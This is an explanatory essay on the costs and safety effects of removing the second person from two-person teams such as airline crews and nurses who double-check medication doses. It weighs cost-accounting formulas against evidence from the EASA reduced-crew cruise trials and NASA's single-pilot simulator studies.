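# When removing one person from a two-person team raises total cost

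## What the second person does and how to count the cost of removing them

Employers often give demanding or dangerous jobs to a pair, with one person doing most of the visible work while the other assists, checks or stands by. In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other works the radio, reads out checklists and watches the instruments. Hospitals ask two nurses to verify certain drug doses, railways put a conductor beside the engineer on freight trains, and breast-screening programs in much of Europe have two people read each mammogram. Whether removing the second person saves money depends on what that person was doing, even when partial automation makes the saving look easy. In partial automation, machines take over some of a job's tasks while a person remains responsible for the rest.

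A co-pilot shares the captain's work when it bunches up, as it does on the approach to a busy airport. Each pilot also watches the other and speaks up about a wrong altitude or a missed switch, which crews call a cross-check. If the captain falls ill or falls asleep, the co-pilot takes over. Engineers call both the cross-check and the takeover redundancy, meaning spare capacity, human or mechanical, that catches an error or steps in when the first person fails. The co-pilot also does side work, such as dealing with a problem in the cabin, and over some years learns to be a captain. In other teams, the second person does less. A nurse who verifies a dose provides a cross-check and little else, while an office junior may do side work and learn the senior's job without checking much.

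Written procedures are a poor guide to which of these services a post delivers. For example, hospitals usually intend nurses' double-checks to be independent, with each nurse working through the patient, drug and dose separately. But *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes practice that varies and includes "primed" checks, in which the two nurses simply confirm the details together. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li, Raban and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but the nurses made an independent one only 36 times. Required checks took 6.4 minutes each on average and showed no significant link with fewer errors. Errors were less likely when nurses chose to double-check a dose that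 didn't require it, but something else about the doses they chose may explain the difference.

Johanna Westbrook, who led that study, now campaigns to end mandatory double-checks. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that second checks in one children's hospital took about 300 nursing hours a day, or roughly $4.5 million a year in pay. It also cites an American pediatric intensive care unit that dropped them for high-risk drugs and saw no rise in errors, length of stay or deaths over 40 months and 4,417 patients. But in Westbrook's own simulation trial, experienced nurses caught more planted errors when a second nurse checked independently, while nurses with under five years' experience did not. The value of a cross-check therefore depends on who makes it and how, and a post can exist for decades without anyone knowing how valuable its check is.

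### The accounting

To judge a removal, set the pay it saves against every cost it creates, whoever bears that cost. Per year,

net saving = W − (S + T + B + Q + R).

W is the pay cost of the removed post. S is the cost of new support staff, such as someone on the ground who assists a lone pilot, or a doctor who reviews a mammogram when the first two readings disagree (called arbitration). T is the cost of technology, training and the changeover, spread over the years they are useful. B is the extra hours, fatigue and any extra pay for whoever remains. Q is lost side work or service. R is the added expected loss from errors and accidents.

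The total cost to the employer can differ widely from the total cost to society, because an employer's books record only what the employer pays. The table gives an invented example in dollars a year.

| Term | Employer's account | Society's account |
|---|---|---|
| W, pay cost of the post | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| S, new support staff | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| T, technology, training, changeover | 10,000 | 10,000 |
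| B, burden on whoever remains | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Q, lost side work or service | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Saving before R | 100,000 | 50,000 |

Overtime pay appears in both columns, but the unpaid part of the remaining worker's fatigue appears only in society's. The same is true of the inconvenience to a passenger who finds nobody to ask for help, unless that passenger stops buying tickets. Society's W is the full $150,000 only if the person who leaves finds other work worth about that much, and a long spell of unemployment would shrink it.

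Q is easy to overlook, because side work rarely appears in a job description. American telephone operators are an extreme case. AT&T began replacing them in the late 1910s with mechanical switches, a technology from the 1880s, and the whole change took nearly a century. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the delay to the links between call switching and nearly every other activity in the business. The machines could connect calls, but AT&T had built a production system that depended on the operators.

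### Errors that get through

Much of the dispute over second persons concerns R, and simple arithmetic helps a lot in working it out. If the first person makes e errors a year and a checker catches a share c of them, e(1 − c) errors get through each year.

In the invented job, where e = 200, a human checker who catches 80 percent of errors lets 40 through each year, while a machine that catches 60 percent lets 80 through. Replacing the person with the machine therefore adds 40 errors a year. In general, it adds e times the difference between the two catch rates, and R is that number times the average cost of an error. Society saves $50,000 before R is subtracted, so the break-even point, where the net saving is zero, is an average error cost of $1,250. If the employer removes the person and installs no machine, 160 more errors get through and the break-even point falls to about $310.

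A machine that catches 90 percent of the errors lets through only 20, fewer than the human checker did, so R is negative and removing the checker both saves money and prevents errors. But e may change when the checker leaves. If the remaining person, now alone and more tired, makes 250 errors instead of 200, the 60 percent machine lets through 100, and the break-even point drops from $1,250 to about $830.

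The catch rate hides a further difficulty. What matters is the share that a checker catches of *this person's* errors, which can be much lower than the share it catches of errors in general. If the person and the checker tend to miss the same cases, they have a shared blind spot, and the checker adds less protection than its test score suggests. Suppose that each of them, working alone, misses 10 percent of the cases that matter. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same case 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the checker catches 90 percent of what the person missed. Now let φ measure the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. When both have the same miss rate m, both miss a case with probability m² + φm(1 − m). Dividing by m and subtracting from one gives the catch rate:

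c = (1 − m)(1 − φ).

The checker catches 53 percent of the person's misses when the correlation between their misses is φ = 0.41, 36 percent at φ = 0.60, and none at φ = 1. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), on AI systems that review code written by other AI systems, describes the limiting case, in which the joint miss rate of two correlated checkers approaches that of either one alone.

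The two middle values of φ come from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which compared the judgments of small human panels with those of AI models on questions about AI safety. The panels and the model scored about the same, 62.5 and 65.3 percent, but erred on different items. Errors correlated at 0.41 between humans and a model, and at 0.60 between two models from different developers. The questions were hard and the error rates high, so these figures may not carry over to a cockpit or a clinic. Still, they suggest that a human checker adds more than a second machine would when a machine already does the first pass. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with this. It found that language models' errors overlap more when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer.

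For a two-person team, the relevant question is whether a person and a machine share more blind spots than two people do. Two radiologists look at the same image after similar training, so their errors overlap too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors rise and fall together, and that instructing the models to reason differently from people did not reliably change this.

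### Accidents too rare to count

Employers can study their records of errors that happen hundreds of times a year. But a company may go a generation without a train collision or an airliner crash, so it may have no record of its own to study.

If an accident costs H, then raising its yearly probability by some amount costs that amount times H. Setting this equal to the saving before R gives the largest rise that the saving can bear:

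break-even rise in yearly accident probability = (saving before R) / H.

Suppose H is $500 million in the invented job. Society's saving of $50,000 is then cancelled out if the removal raises the accident probability by 1 in 10,000 per post per year. If insurers, victims and taxpayers bear four-fifths of the loss, the employer bears $100 million, and its saving of $100,000 exceeds its added expected loss for any rise below 1 in 1,000. Between those two figures, the removal saves the employer money but costs society more than it saves.

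A rise of 1 in 10,000 in each post's yearly accident risk would be too small to detect in practice. Suppose an industry that had one accident every ten years removes 1,000 such posts. At society's break-even point it should expect two every ten years, or four in twenty years instead of two. But accidents arrive irregularly. If the rate had not changed, chance alone would produce four or more in twenty years about 14 percent of the time. If the rate had doubled, the industry would still see two or fewer about 24 percent of the time. Investigators would need about 90 years of records to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Over 90 years the equipment, the rules and the traffic would all change, so nobody could attribute the difference to the crew.

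A clean record after a crew cut, or a bad accident soon afterward, is therefore weak evidence of whether the cut was safe. Both sides in these disputes have to rely on simulator trials, near misses and measures of fatigue, which happen often enough to be counted but are only indirectly related to accidents.

### The job that remains

So far the remaining person has done the same job alone, but automation usually changes the job as well. In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about chemical and other process plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody knew how to automate. Two of these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed to do either.

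The skill needed to take over fades without use. A person who has watched an automatic process for years may handle the controls like a beginner, just when something has gone wrong and more skill than usual is needed. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Plant operators who ran things by hand would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, according to laboratory work Bainbridge cited. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the attention problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing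 what they are.

Her final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the most spending on training, because operators no longer get practice from ordinary work. An employer who attributes all of W to the machine and budgets for a short conversion course has probably set T too low.

Trusting the machine too much is a separate problem from wandering attention. Skitka's *Automation* reports experiments for NASA in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to 65 percent of these events, against 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction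 that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about four times out of six. The aided group still did better over all 100 events, with 89 percent correct against 84, because the aid was usually right.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 pairs with 48 people working alone, all using the same fallible aid. The pairs made as many errors of both types as the individuals. Explicit warnings about over-trust did help, reducing the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6. The subjects were students, and the "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to do, so a trained crew might do better. However, Skitka's report mentions a parallel study in which over-trust persisted among pairs of professional pilots, though that study had no lone pilots for comparison. If the finding holds, it weakens the case for keeping the second person,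 because two people who rely on the same machine tend to miss what it misses, and c for the human cross-check may already have fallen before anyone proposes to remove the post.

Removing the second person also removes the position in which the next senior person would have learned the work. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this concern with an organization that decides each period how much human skill to maintain. A better automatic checker makes additional skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organization rationally maintains less. In an illustration with assumed numbers, the best checker raises detection in normal times from 87 to 99 percent of errors. When it first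 fails, staff catch 21.5 percent, compared with 75 percent in the organization with the weakest checker. Promising to retrain people later does not close the gap. If training takes four periods to have an effect and a tenth of existing skill fades each period, the organization has to start with 37 percent more skill than it needs.

There is less real evidence on lost skill. Gan and Gan cite a study in which doctors who had begun using AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could account for some of the drop.

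### One weak link, and automation that saves little

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) addresses the same questions with an economic model of production. The title refers to the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction. In the model, a product requires n tasks, and each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives, on average, when that worker performs a task. A q of 0.95 might mean a 95 percent chance of perfect work and a 5 percent chance of ruining the product. Expected output is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, so if ten workers with a q of 0.95 each perform one task, the product keeps on average about 60 percent of its full value.

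Because the qualities multiply, a checker's value depends on everything else in the chain. If a second person catches 80 percent of the ruinous mistakes in one of those ten tasks, that task's q rises from 0.95 to 0.99, and the expected value of the product rises by about 2.5 percent of its full value. That is $2,500 on a product worth $100,000 and $2.5 million on one worth $100 million, for the same work. Kremer assumes that workers' mistakes are independent, which is more plausible for separate people doing separate tasks than for one tired person doing two people's tasks.

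Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, put machines into this framework. A worker has a fixed amount of time, and when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. The gain depends on where the bottlenecks are, so the average share of a job that a machine could do is a poor predictor of what happens to the worker. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) adds that the order of the steps also matters. In a two-person team, the person who remains has more time for the hard parts if the machine takes over more work than the second person did, but less time for every task if some of the second person's tasks fall to them. In a multiplying chain, the losses from having less time compound. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) gives another reason B can rise. In its model, the firm does not know which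 tasks its workers mind doing, and when it knows little enough about this, automating one task can raise the cost of getting the others done.

Dividing work between people and AI may be a lasting arrangement rather than a step toward full automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the last few points of accuracy are often the most expensive to get from an AI system, so accepting less accuracy from it and leaving the rest to people can be the cheapest option in the long run. But people check work slowly and at high cost, and their checking doesn't improve as fast as the machines do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that firms under this pressure will deploy unverified work and let hidden risk build up. In the formula, W leaves the budget immediately, while R accumulates unnoticed.

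The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" technology when its gains barely cover its costs. It displaces workers, as all automation of their tasks does, but raises productivity so little that it creates hardly any new demand for labor elsewhere. In an account published by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant, which brought delays and malfunctions and which Elon Musk later called a mistake. Tesla at least bore the cost itself. In the invented job above, if an error costs $1,250 and customers bear most of that, the employer still comes out ahead by removing the post, even though society gains nothing.

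## One pilot at the controls while the other sleeps

Airlines put three or four pilots on their longest flights so that they can take turns sleeping while two stay in the cockpit. Because they can rest, the rules allow them a longer working day than a two-pilot crew. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed carrying only two pilots on such flights. During cruise, one would fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes while the other slept. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), also known as reduced-crew cruise. Airlines would cut the third or fourth pilot's post, but the flight would lose the second person awake in the cockpit during those periods.

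European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet, but one flies alone for a few minutes whenever the other visits the toilet. A pilot may also take "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit seat, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly before touching the controls. Supporters can describe reduced-crew cruise as an extension of accepted practice, though a pilot would be alone for two or three times as long.

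According to *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025), manufacturers approached EASA with the idea of having one pilot fly while the other rests. They argued that cockpit automation, combined with new procedures and training, already allows long stretches of cruise with one pilot at the controls, and that this could later lead to flights with a single pilot on board. The attraction is that a crew of two could fly longer flights, according to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025), which lists Airbus, Dassault and Embraer as the manufacturers consulted.

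EASA commissioned a study to establish whether a flight with one pilot asleep could be as safe as one with both awake. The EU's research budget paid for the study, which ran from 2022 to 2025. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led it, and the German Aerospace Center ran the simulator trials.

### Nine crews in an A350

In September 2024, nine crews each flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 training simulator in Munich (Niedermeier and Buch 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The captain always left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone, because a captain left alone might have handled everything without calling anyone. The captains stayed awake. A researcher took each one to a briefing room or a coffee bar and brought him back two or three minutes after the lone pilot pressed the call button. To imitate the grogginess of someone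 just woken, the captain then had to stay out of all actions and decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

In the first emergency, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger ten minutes after the captain left. The passenger was unconscious at twenty minutes and seemed to be recovering at thirty, but at thirty-five a doctor on board diagnosed a heart attack and asked for an immediate landing. Meanwhile, bad weather closed Lisbon, the obvious diversion airport. In the second emergency, on a flight from Munich to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated and the lone pilot had to shut it down. As the captain sat down again, the other system began to lose fluid, so the aircraft had to rely on its electrical backup and needed a much longer runway.

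Afterward the pilots rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, here with scales from 0 to 10. For the time alone in the medical emergency, the median rating of mental demand was 3.0, with ratings from 1 to 8.5. In the hydraulic emergency the median was 7.9, though two pilots gave the maximum of 10 and two gave 0. Once the captain was back on duty, the median was 4.0 in the medical emergency and 6.8 in the hydraulic one, so his return reduced mental demand only a little in the hydraulic emergency.

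These ratings probably understate the load of working alone in an emergency. The waiting rule was meant to keep the captain from helping, but five of the nine captains broke it in the medical emergency and six in the hydraulic one, often by starting calculations for the landing. The A350's autopilot also kept working throughout. Several pilots said the same failure would have been far harder in an older or less automated Airbus.

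The medical emergency had no obvious moment to call for help. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin because they expected the work to grow. The other five waited until the doctor asked for a landing. Pilots who called early generally reported a lower workload, although the highest workload rating came from one who called fairly early but then chose an airport so close that the crew had to rush the descent. Almost every pilot mentioned the social pressure not to wake a colleague unnecessarily, which is stronger when the colleague is the boss. Some said they would probably have waited longer on a real flight.

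One pilot who waited then diverted to Lisbon because he had missed the notice that it had closed. When the captain came back, he at first asked air traffic control for directions to Lisbon too. The pilot noticed his mistake only when they reviewed the decision together and he had to explain it. The detour added a few minutes of flying. In another crew, the returning captain chose Lisbon first, without noticing the closure. A colleague who has been away can repeat an error or introduce one, so the structured review helped more than the mere presence of a second person.

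In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot chose an airport before the captain was back on duty, and the crew later changed that choice in four of them. In two of those four, the crews took an aircraft with a double hydraulic failure to London, about an hour farther away, because they had left the thrust reversers out of the landing calculation. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the omission was deliberate, and they consider it debatable whether the longer runway was worth the longer flight.

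The lone pilots also did many things right. All nine switched off the correct hydraulic pumps, and several read the checklist aloud to themselves because there was no other pilot to read it to. But one, who blamed his workload, accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed because a warning went off.

Niedermeier and Buch repeatedly point out that the trial cannot provide probabilities. Even if nine out of nine crews handled an emergency well, the true failure rate could be as high as 28 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The trial also had no comparison group of crews who stayed together throughout, which NASA included in a 737 simulator experiment on single-pilot flight. The trial therefore shows which mistakes a lone pilot can make, but not how much more often a lone pilot makes them than two pilots together.

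### Waking up to an engine fire

A second trial, in an A320 simulator in Braunschweig, let the resting pilot actually sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, studied sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking after waking. They had planned for ten crews to come twice each, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews for one visit each, partly because they paid only expenses and the subject had become politically sensitive among pilots.

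The pilots reported for duty at three in the morning after less than four hours of sleep. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat, with electrodes on his face recording his sleep. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, the captain woke the first officer, and three minutes later an engine caught fire. The first two crews faced the same fire well after the first officer had recovered.

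The woken crews did the urgent steps almost as quickly as the rested crews. On average they pushed the fire button after 1.0 minute, compared with 0.9 for the rested crews, and released the first extinguisher after 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. They took longer to clear the warning completely, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, but that step is not urgent, and one crew that needed 11 minutes accounts for most of the gap. In one of the three woken crews, however, the first officer judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could.

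Even apart from the small sample, this null result offers limited reassurance. The researchers recorded the sleep of only two of the woken pilots, and both had been in light sleep, which causes less grogginess than deep sleep. The outcome measured was speed, but earlier research suggests that sleep inertia harms accuracy more. Handling an engine fire with a checklist also requires little judgment, unlike choosing an airport in bad weather, a choice that Fischer and colleagues could not analyze with so few crews.

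One captain suggested that in an emergency the pilot who had been flying might be a bigger problem than the one who had been asleep. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone. After an hour and a half, the two who flew the full period averaged 8.5 on a nine-point sleepiness scale. They rated their workload at the bottom of a five-point scale and their boredom at 6 out of 7. Several captains thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This fits the half-hour limit on visual attention that Bainbridge cited.

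Some of that fatigue came from the early start, and the trial's rules denied the captains coffee and snacks. The trial had no comparison crew that flew the same route together, so nobody can separate the effect of being alone from the effect of being up since the middle of the night. The benefit to the sleeper was also uncertain. In the two undisturbed crews, one first officer felt clearly fresher than his captain afterward and the other felt just as tired, despite an average of 99 minutes of sleep. Crews may sleep less than that on real flights. An older study by TNO, a Dutch research organization, estimated that a pilot in a bunk usually sleeps for at least 25 percent of the rest period, or about half an hour of the trial's 130 minutes.

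### What nobody could replace

Zon and Roelen combined the two trials with interviews, a survey of European pilots and earlier research. They then went through about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, and asked what would do the second pilot's work in each. They found no adequate substitute for several functions.

In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. A human colleague notices odd control inputs, sweating or a change in skin color, and can ask a question. No single instrument does all of this. Eye-tracking cameras can detect drooping eyelids, but sunglasses and changing light may defeat them, and pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes. Software that looks for illogical control inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a healthy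 pilot may touch nothing for a long time. A "dead-man's" button, like those on trains, would have to avoid false alarms and not interrupt other work.

Flight attendants could look in every 15 minutes. A pilot who fell ill at a random moment would then wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next visit, five times as long as a colleague needs to notice, and the attendant might miss subtle cases. Cargo flights usually have no flight attendants. Simons and Maher (2025), in an aviation medicine article, also consider the available sensors too unreliable. Manufacturers told the researchers that their aircraft would have monitoring systems but gave no details, so nobody could test whether these would do better.

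Today's crews are not fully alert either. Three in four European pilots in a European Cockpit Association survey reported microsleeps in the cockpit, according to the German news report *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*. When two pilots are in their seats, one is usually awake if the other has a microsleep.

Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes after waking, and people judge their own poorly. Zon and Roelen therefore want the woken pilot kept away from the controls and from decisions at first, but they expect low compliance with any fixed waiting time, and the evidence from the A350 captains supports that expectation. Some emergencies also leave no time to wait. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and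 put on an oxygen mask.

An aircraft system could cross-check some predictable actions, such as which engine a pilot is about to shut down, but with current technology it could not check every decision. The lone pilot has to check the rest himself, and the researchers found no procedure or device that makes up for the missing colleague.

Before each sleep the two pilots have to go through the aircraft's state, the weather and the airports they might need, and afterward the one who flew has to tell the other what happened. This is extra work, and after an emergency the lone pilot has to do it when there is the least time. In the A350's hydraulic emergency, the researchers logged the prescribed briefing for only three of nine crews. A320 crews said it was hard to come together again as a team after an interrupted rest.

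Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between trips to the toilet, and some medical conditions shorten the interval. A lone pilot must stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. If he cannot wait until the other pilot has fully woken up, the aircraft has one pilot out of the cockpit and another who is barely awake. Most of the A320 crews wanted shorter periods alone at the controls, mainly for this reason, but that would mean less sleep and more handovers.

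Pilots in the A320 trial also worried that first officers would learn less on the job if one of the two was often asleep.

### The saving that the study assumed away

Zon and Roelen also went through an airline's costs, from fuel to insurance, and expected reduced-crew cruise to leave nearly all of them unchanged. They expected new costs for equipment that detects an unwell pilot, keeps the aircraft safe until the other takes over, limits the lone pilot's workload and brings the woken pilot up to date. Airlines would also have to write procedures and retrain crews, though Zon and Roelen thought the training would cost little compared with what airlines already spend on it. They did not estimate the size of these costs. They expected no economic benefit, because they assumed that flight-time limits, the legal caps on how long a crew may work, would stay the same.

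That assumption rules out the saving. Under present limits, two pilots can fly only the routes that two pilots may already fly. Letting one of them sleep on those routes costs money and removes nobody, so W in the net-saving formula is zero. An airline saves a salary only on longer flights that now need a third or fourth pilot. For that, the limits would have to allow two pilots a longer day because they could sleep while the other flew alone. Zon and Roelen describe the aim of the concept as fewer pilots on long-haul flights, and they acknowledge that longer duty periods might bring economic benefits, but they found no sign that anyone planned to change the limits.

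Suppose, as an invented example, that an aircraft flies 4,800 hours a year on routes that need three pilots, and that each pilot flies 800 hours and costs the airline $250,000 a year. Each seat therefore takes six pilots, so dropping the third pilot from every flight saves $1.5 million a year. If equipment and training cost $500,000 a year, the airline gains $1 million per aircraft. If the limits stay as they are, it saves nothing and loses the $500,000.

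The example also suggests why regulators do not settle the question by cost alone. Suppose a crash kills 300 people and society values each life at $10 million, for a total of $3 billion. The $1 million saving then breaks even if each aircraft's yearly risk of a crash rises by 1 in 3,000, which means one additional crash every three years in a fleet of 1,000. EASA instead requires a level of safety equivalent to today's, which allows no rise in risk, however large the saving.

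Relaxing the limits would also change how the lone pilot behaves. If a flight is legal only when both pilots get their planned sleep, calling for help early can mean that the crew runs out of permitted hours before the destination. A pilot with a sick passenger would then have to choose between waiting to see and making a call that could lead to an unscheduled landing, with hundreds of people to rebook. Pilots in both trials raised this concern. Five of the nine A350 pilots waited for the doctor's request before calling, even though calling early had no such consequence in the simulator. The rule change that would produce the saving would therefore also add to the risk, by an amount nobody has measured.

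Research on long duty periods gives little support for a longer day with two pilots. A literature search for EASA found no relevant studies of duties over 13 hours that start at the most favorable time of day, and research was especially lacking for two-pilot crews. EASA's *Merge of the Results of the Current and Previous Contract* links longer duties to a higher probability of high fatigue at the start of the last descent, when a reduced crew would need both pilots fit to land. The crews in that research worked under existing rules, so the result is weak evidence of how far a long sleep in cruise might offset the effect.

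### Where the proposal stands

The study concluded in June 2025 that nobody can currently demonstrate equivalent safety for reduced-crew cruise. EASA adopted this finding but noted that it takes today's cockpits as the reference and holds within the limits of the research. The finding doesn't establish that reduced-crew cruise is more dangerous by any particular amount.

Manufacturers can fairly reply that the researchers tested an existing A350, without the equipment that a cockpit designed for one pilot would have. Crews in the trial suggested some of that equipment: a system that recommends an airport based on the weather, the runway and any failures, and automatic checks before irreversible actions. One pilot proposed starting only on the North Atlantic routes, where professional crews and controllers exchange text messages instead of relying on the radio. But the manufacturers withheld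 the details of their own designs, so the researchers could not take those designs into account.

EASA has since turned its rulemaking toward advanced cockpit technology on flights with two pilots. Before it considers smaller crews, it wants evidence from these flights that systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness and health are beneficial. Testing a monitoring system beside a second pilot would let airlines learn how often each detects a problem the other misses, without having to depend on the system. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September 2026 that EASA was moving toward specific requirements for AI in aviation as companies demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne. That same month, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended exemptions that let one person fly certain small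 two-pilot Cessna jets.

Pilots' unions oppose the concept outright, objecting to both the principle and the present equipment. They argue that two pilots check each other, share the work when things go wrong and can replace each other. Pilots also have jobs at stake, and manufacturers have sales at stake. Ferraiuolo recounts that the study project, in agreement with EASA, stayed off social media and away from public conferences because the subject had become so sensitive.

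The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026. Its member unions had voted in October 2024 to resist any cut to two-pilot crews. The ITF's December 6 press release, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, treats reduced-crew cruise as an active proposal from manufacturers, backed by some airlines.

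## One pilot for the whole flight

In a single-pilot operation, only one pilot is on board from take-off to landing, so there is no resting colleague to call. Supporters see it as the next step in a long trend. In the 1950s an airliner typically had five people in the cockpit: a captain, a first officer (the co-pilot), a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, a paper on NASA's research into smaller crews, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues trace how the number fell to two. Better radios made the radio operator unnecessary, and inertial navigation systems, which work out an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who looked after the engines and aircraft systems, went last. The captain and first officer took over the remaining work, which equipment had made much lighter, and the airlines saved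 more in pay than they spent on the equipment.

### How the flight engineer's job ended

In the United States, the argument reached its peak over the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, which the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, wanted a third crew member. A deal averted a walkout in March 1981, and President Reagan then appointed a task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. Its three members had 120 days to complete their work. In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) unanimously judged the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots. They expected the upcoming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310 to be safe with two pilots as well, provided that airlines added relief crews on flights longer than about eight hours.

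They could study real flights because two-pilot jets had been in service since the mid-1960s and made 42 percent of scheduled US passenger departures in 1980. Investigators had listed a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of 230 accidents between 1971 and 1980. Two-person crews had 1.46 of these crew-related accidents per million departures, and three-person crews had 1.73. Per million flight hours, two-person crews had the higher rate, 1.58 compared with 0.96, partly because three-person crews flew longer flights and most accidents happen near airports. Neither difference was statistically significant.

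Other records suggested that the third person contributed something. In voluntary incident reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often. In 37 percent of the near collisions that three-person crews reported noticing in time to act, the third member had spotted the other aircraft first. The task force gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them. It concluded that two-person crews were "at least as safe", a slightly stronger claim than its finding that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable. But that finding rested on 19 million departures by two-person crews, far more evidence than any simulator can supply.

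Automation at the time mostly took over routine control and the monitoring of equipment. The FAA counted ten changes in the DC-9-80 that reduced the pilots' workload compared with the previous model. Nine eliminated a task, and the tenth combined the autopilot, automatic throttle and related systems in one digital system. On the 757 and 767, Boeing automated the operation and monitoring of aircraft systems, which it said computers could do more reliably than a third crew member. ALPA eventually accepted two-person crews after testing showed they were safe, according to its *Aviation's Safeguard*.

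When the engineer left, two people who could fly the aircraft remained, but without the first officer, nobody on board can check the captain's decisions or take over. Matessa and colleagues therefore doubt that more cockpit automation will be enough this time. A lone pilot will sometimes need another person's help with a complex problem, and if the pilot collapses, someone or something else has to land the aircraft. When the 1981 task force approved two-person crews, it also recommended that airlines train pilots to recognize a colleague who is subtly incapacitated, a safeguard that requires a second pilot.

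### Eighteen crews in a 737

NASA and the FAA used a Boeing 737-800 simulator in Oklahoma City to test what happens when the second pilot is missing. Eighteen two-pilot crews from five airlines flew the route from Denver to Albuquerque over two days, with and without equipment failures. For each of six failures, six runs had both pilots in the cockpit, six had a temporarily absent captain, and six had one pilot flying alone. The absent captain stayed in his seat but could not see or hear what was happening, and he could not rejoin until two minutes after the first warning. The pilots received no extra training or equipment, so the trial measured how far an existing cockpit is from being ready for one pilot.

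In *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, Kramer, Etherington and colleagues describe a large hydraulic leak at 36,000 feet, five minutes before the descent. Crews of two took 0.9 minutes on average to start the right checklist. Crews whose captain was absent and pilots flying alone took about three times as long. The two-minute wait for the captain explains nearly all of the first group's delay, since only one of the six first officers started the checklist before the captain returned. The lone pilots had no one to wait for, but the failure disconnected their autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while finding the handbook and the right page.

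Two of the six lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One put the automation in the wrong mode and lost almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. The other set the lower altitude that controllers had cleared him to, then turned to the checklists. At the planned point the automatic throttle reduced power and the aircraft, with no autopilot engaged, began to descend on its own. It lost 12,000 feet in almost ten minutes before he learned from the checklist that the second autopilot still worked. He had permission to descend but had not meant to start then.

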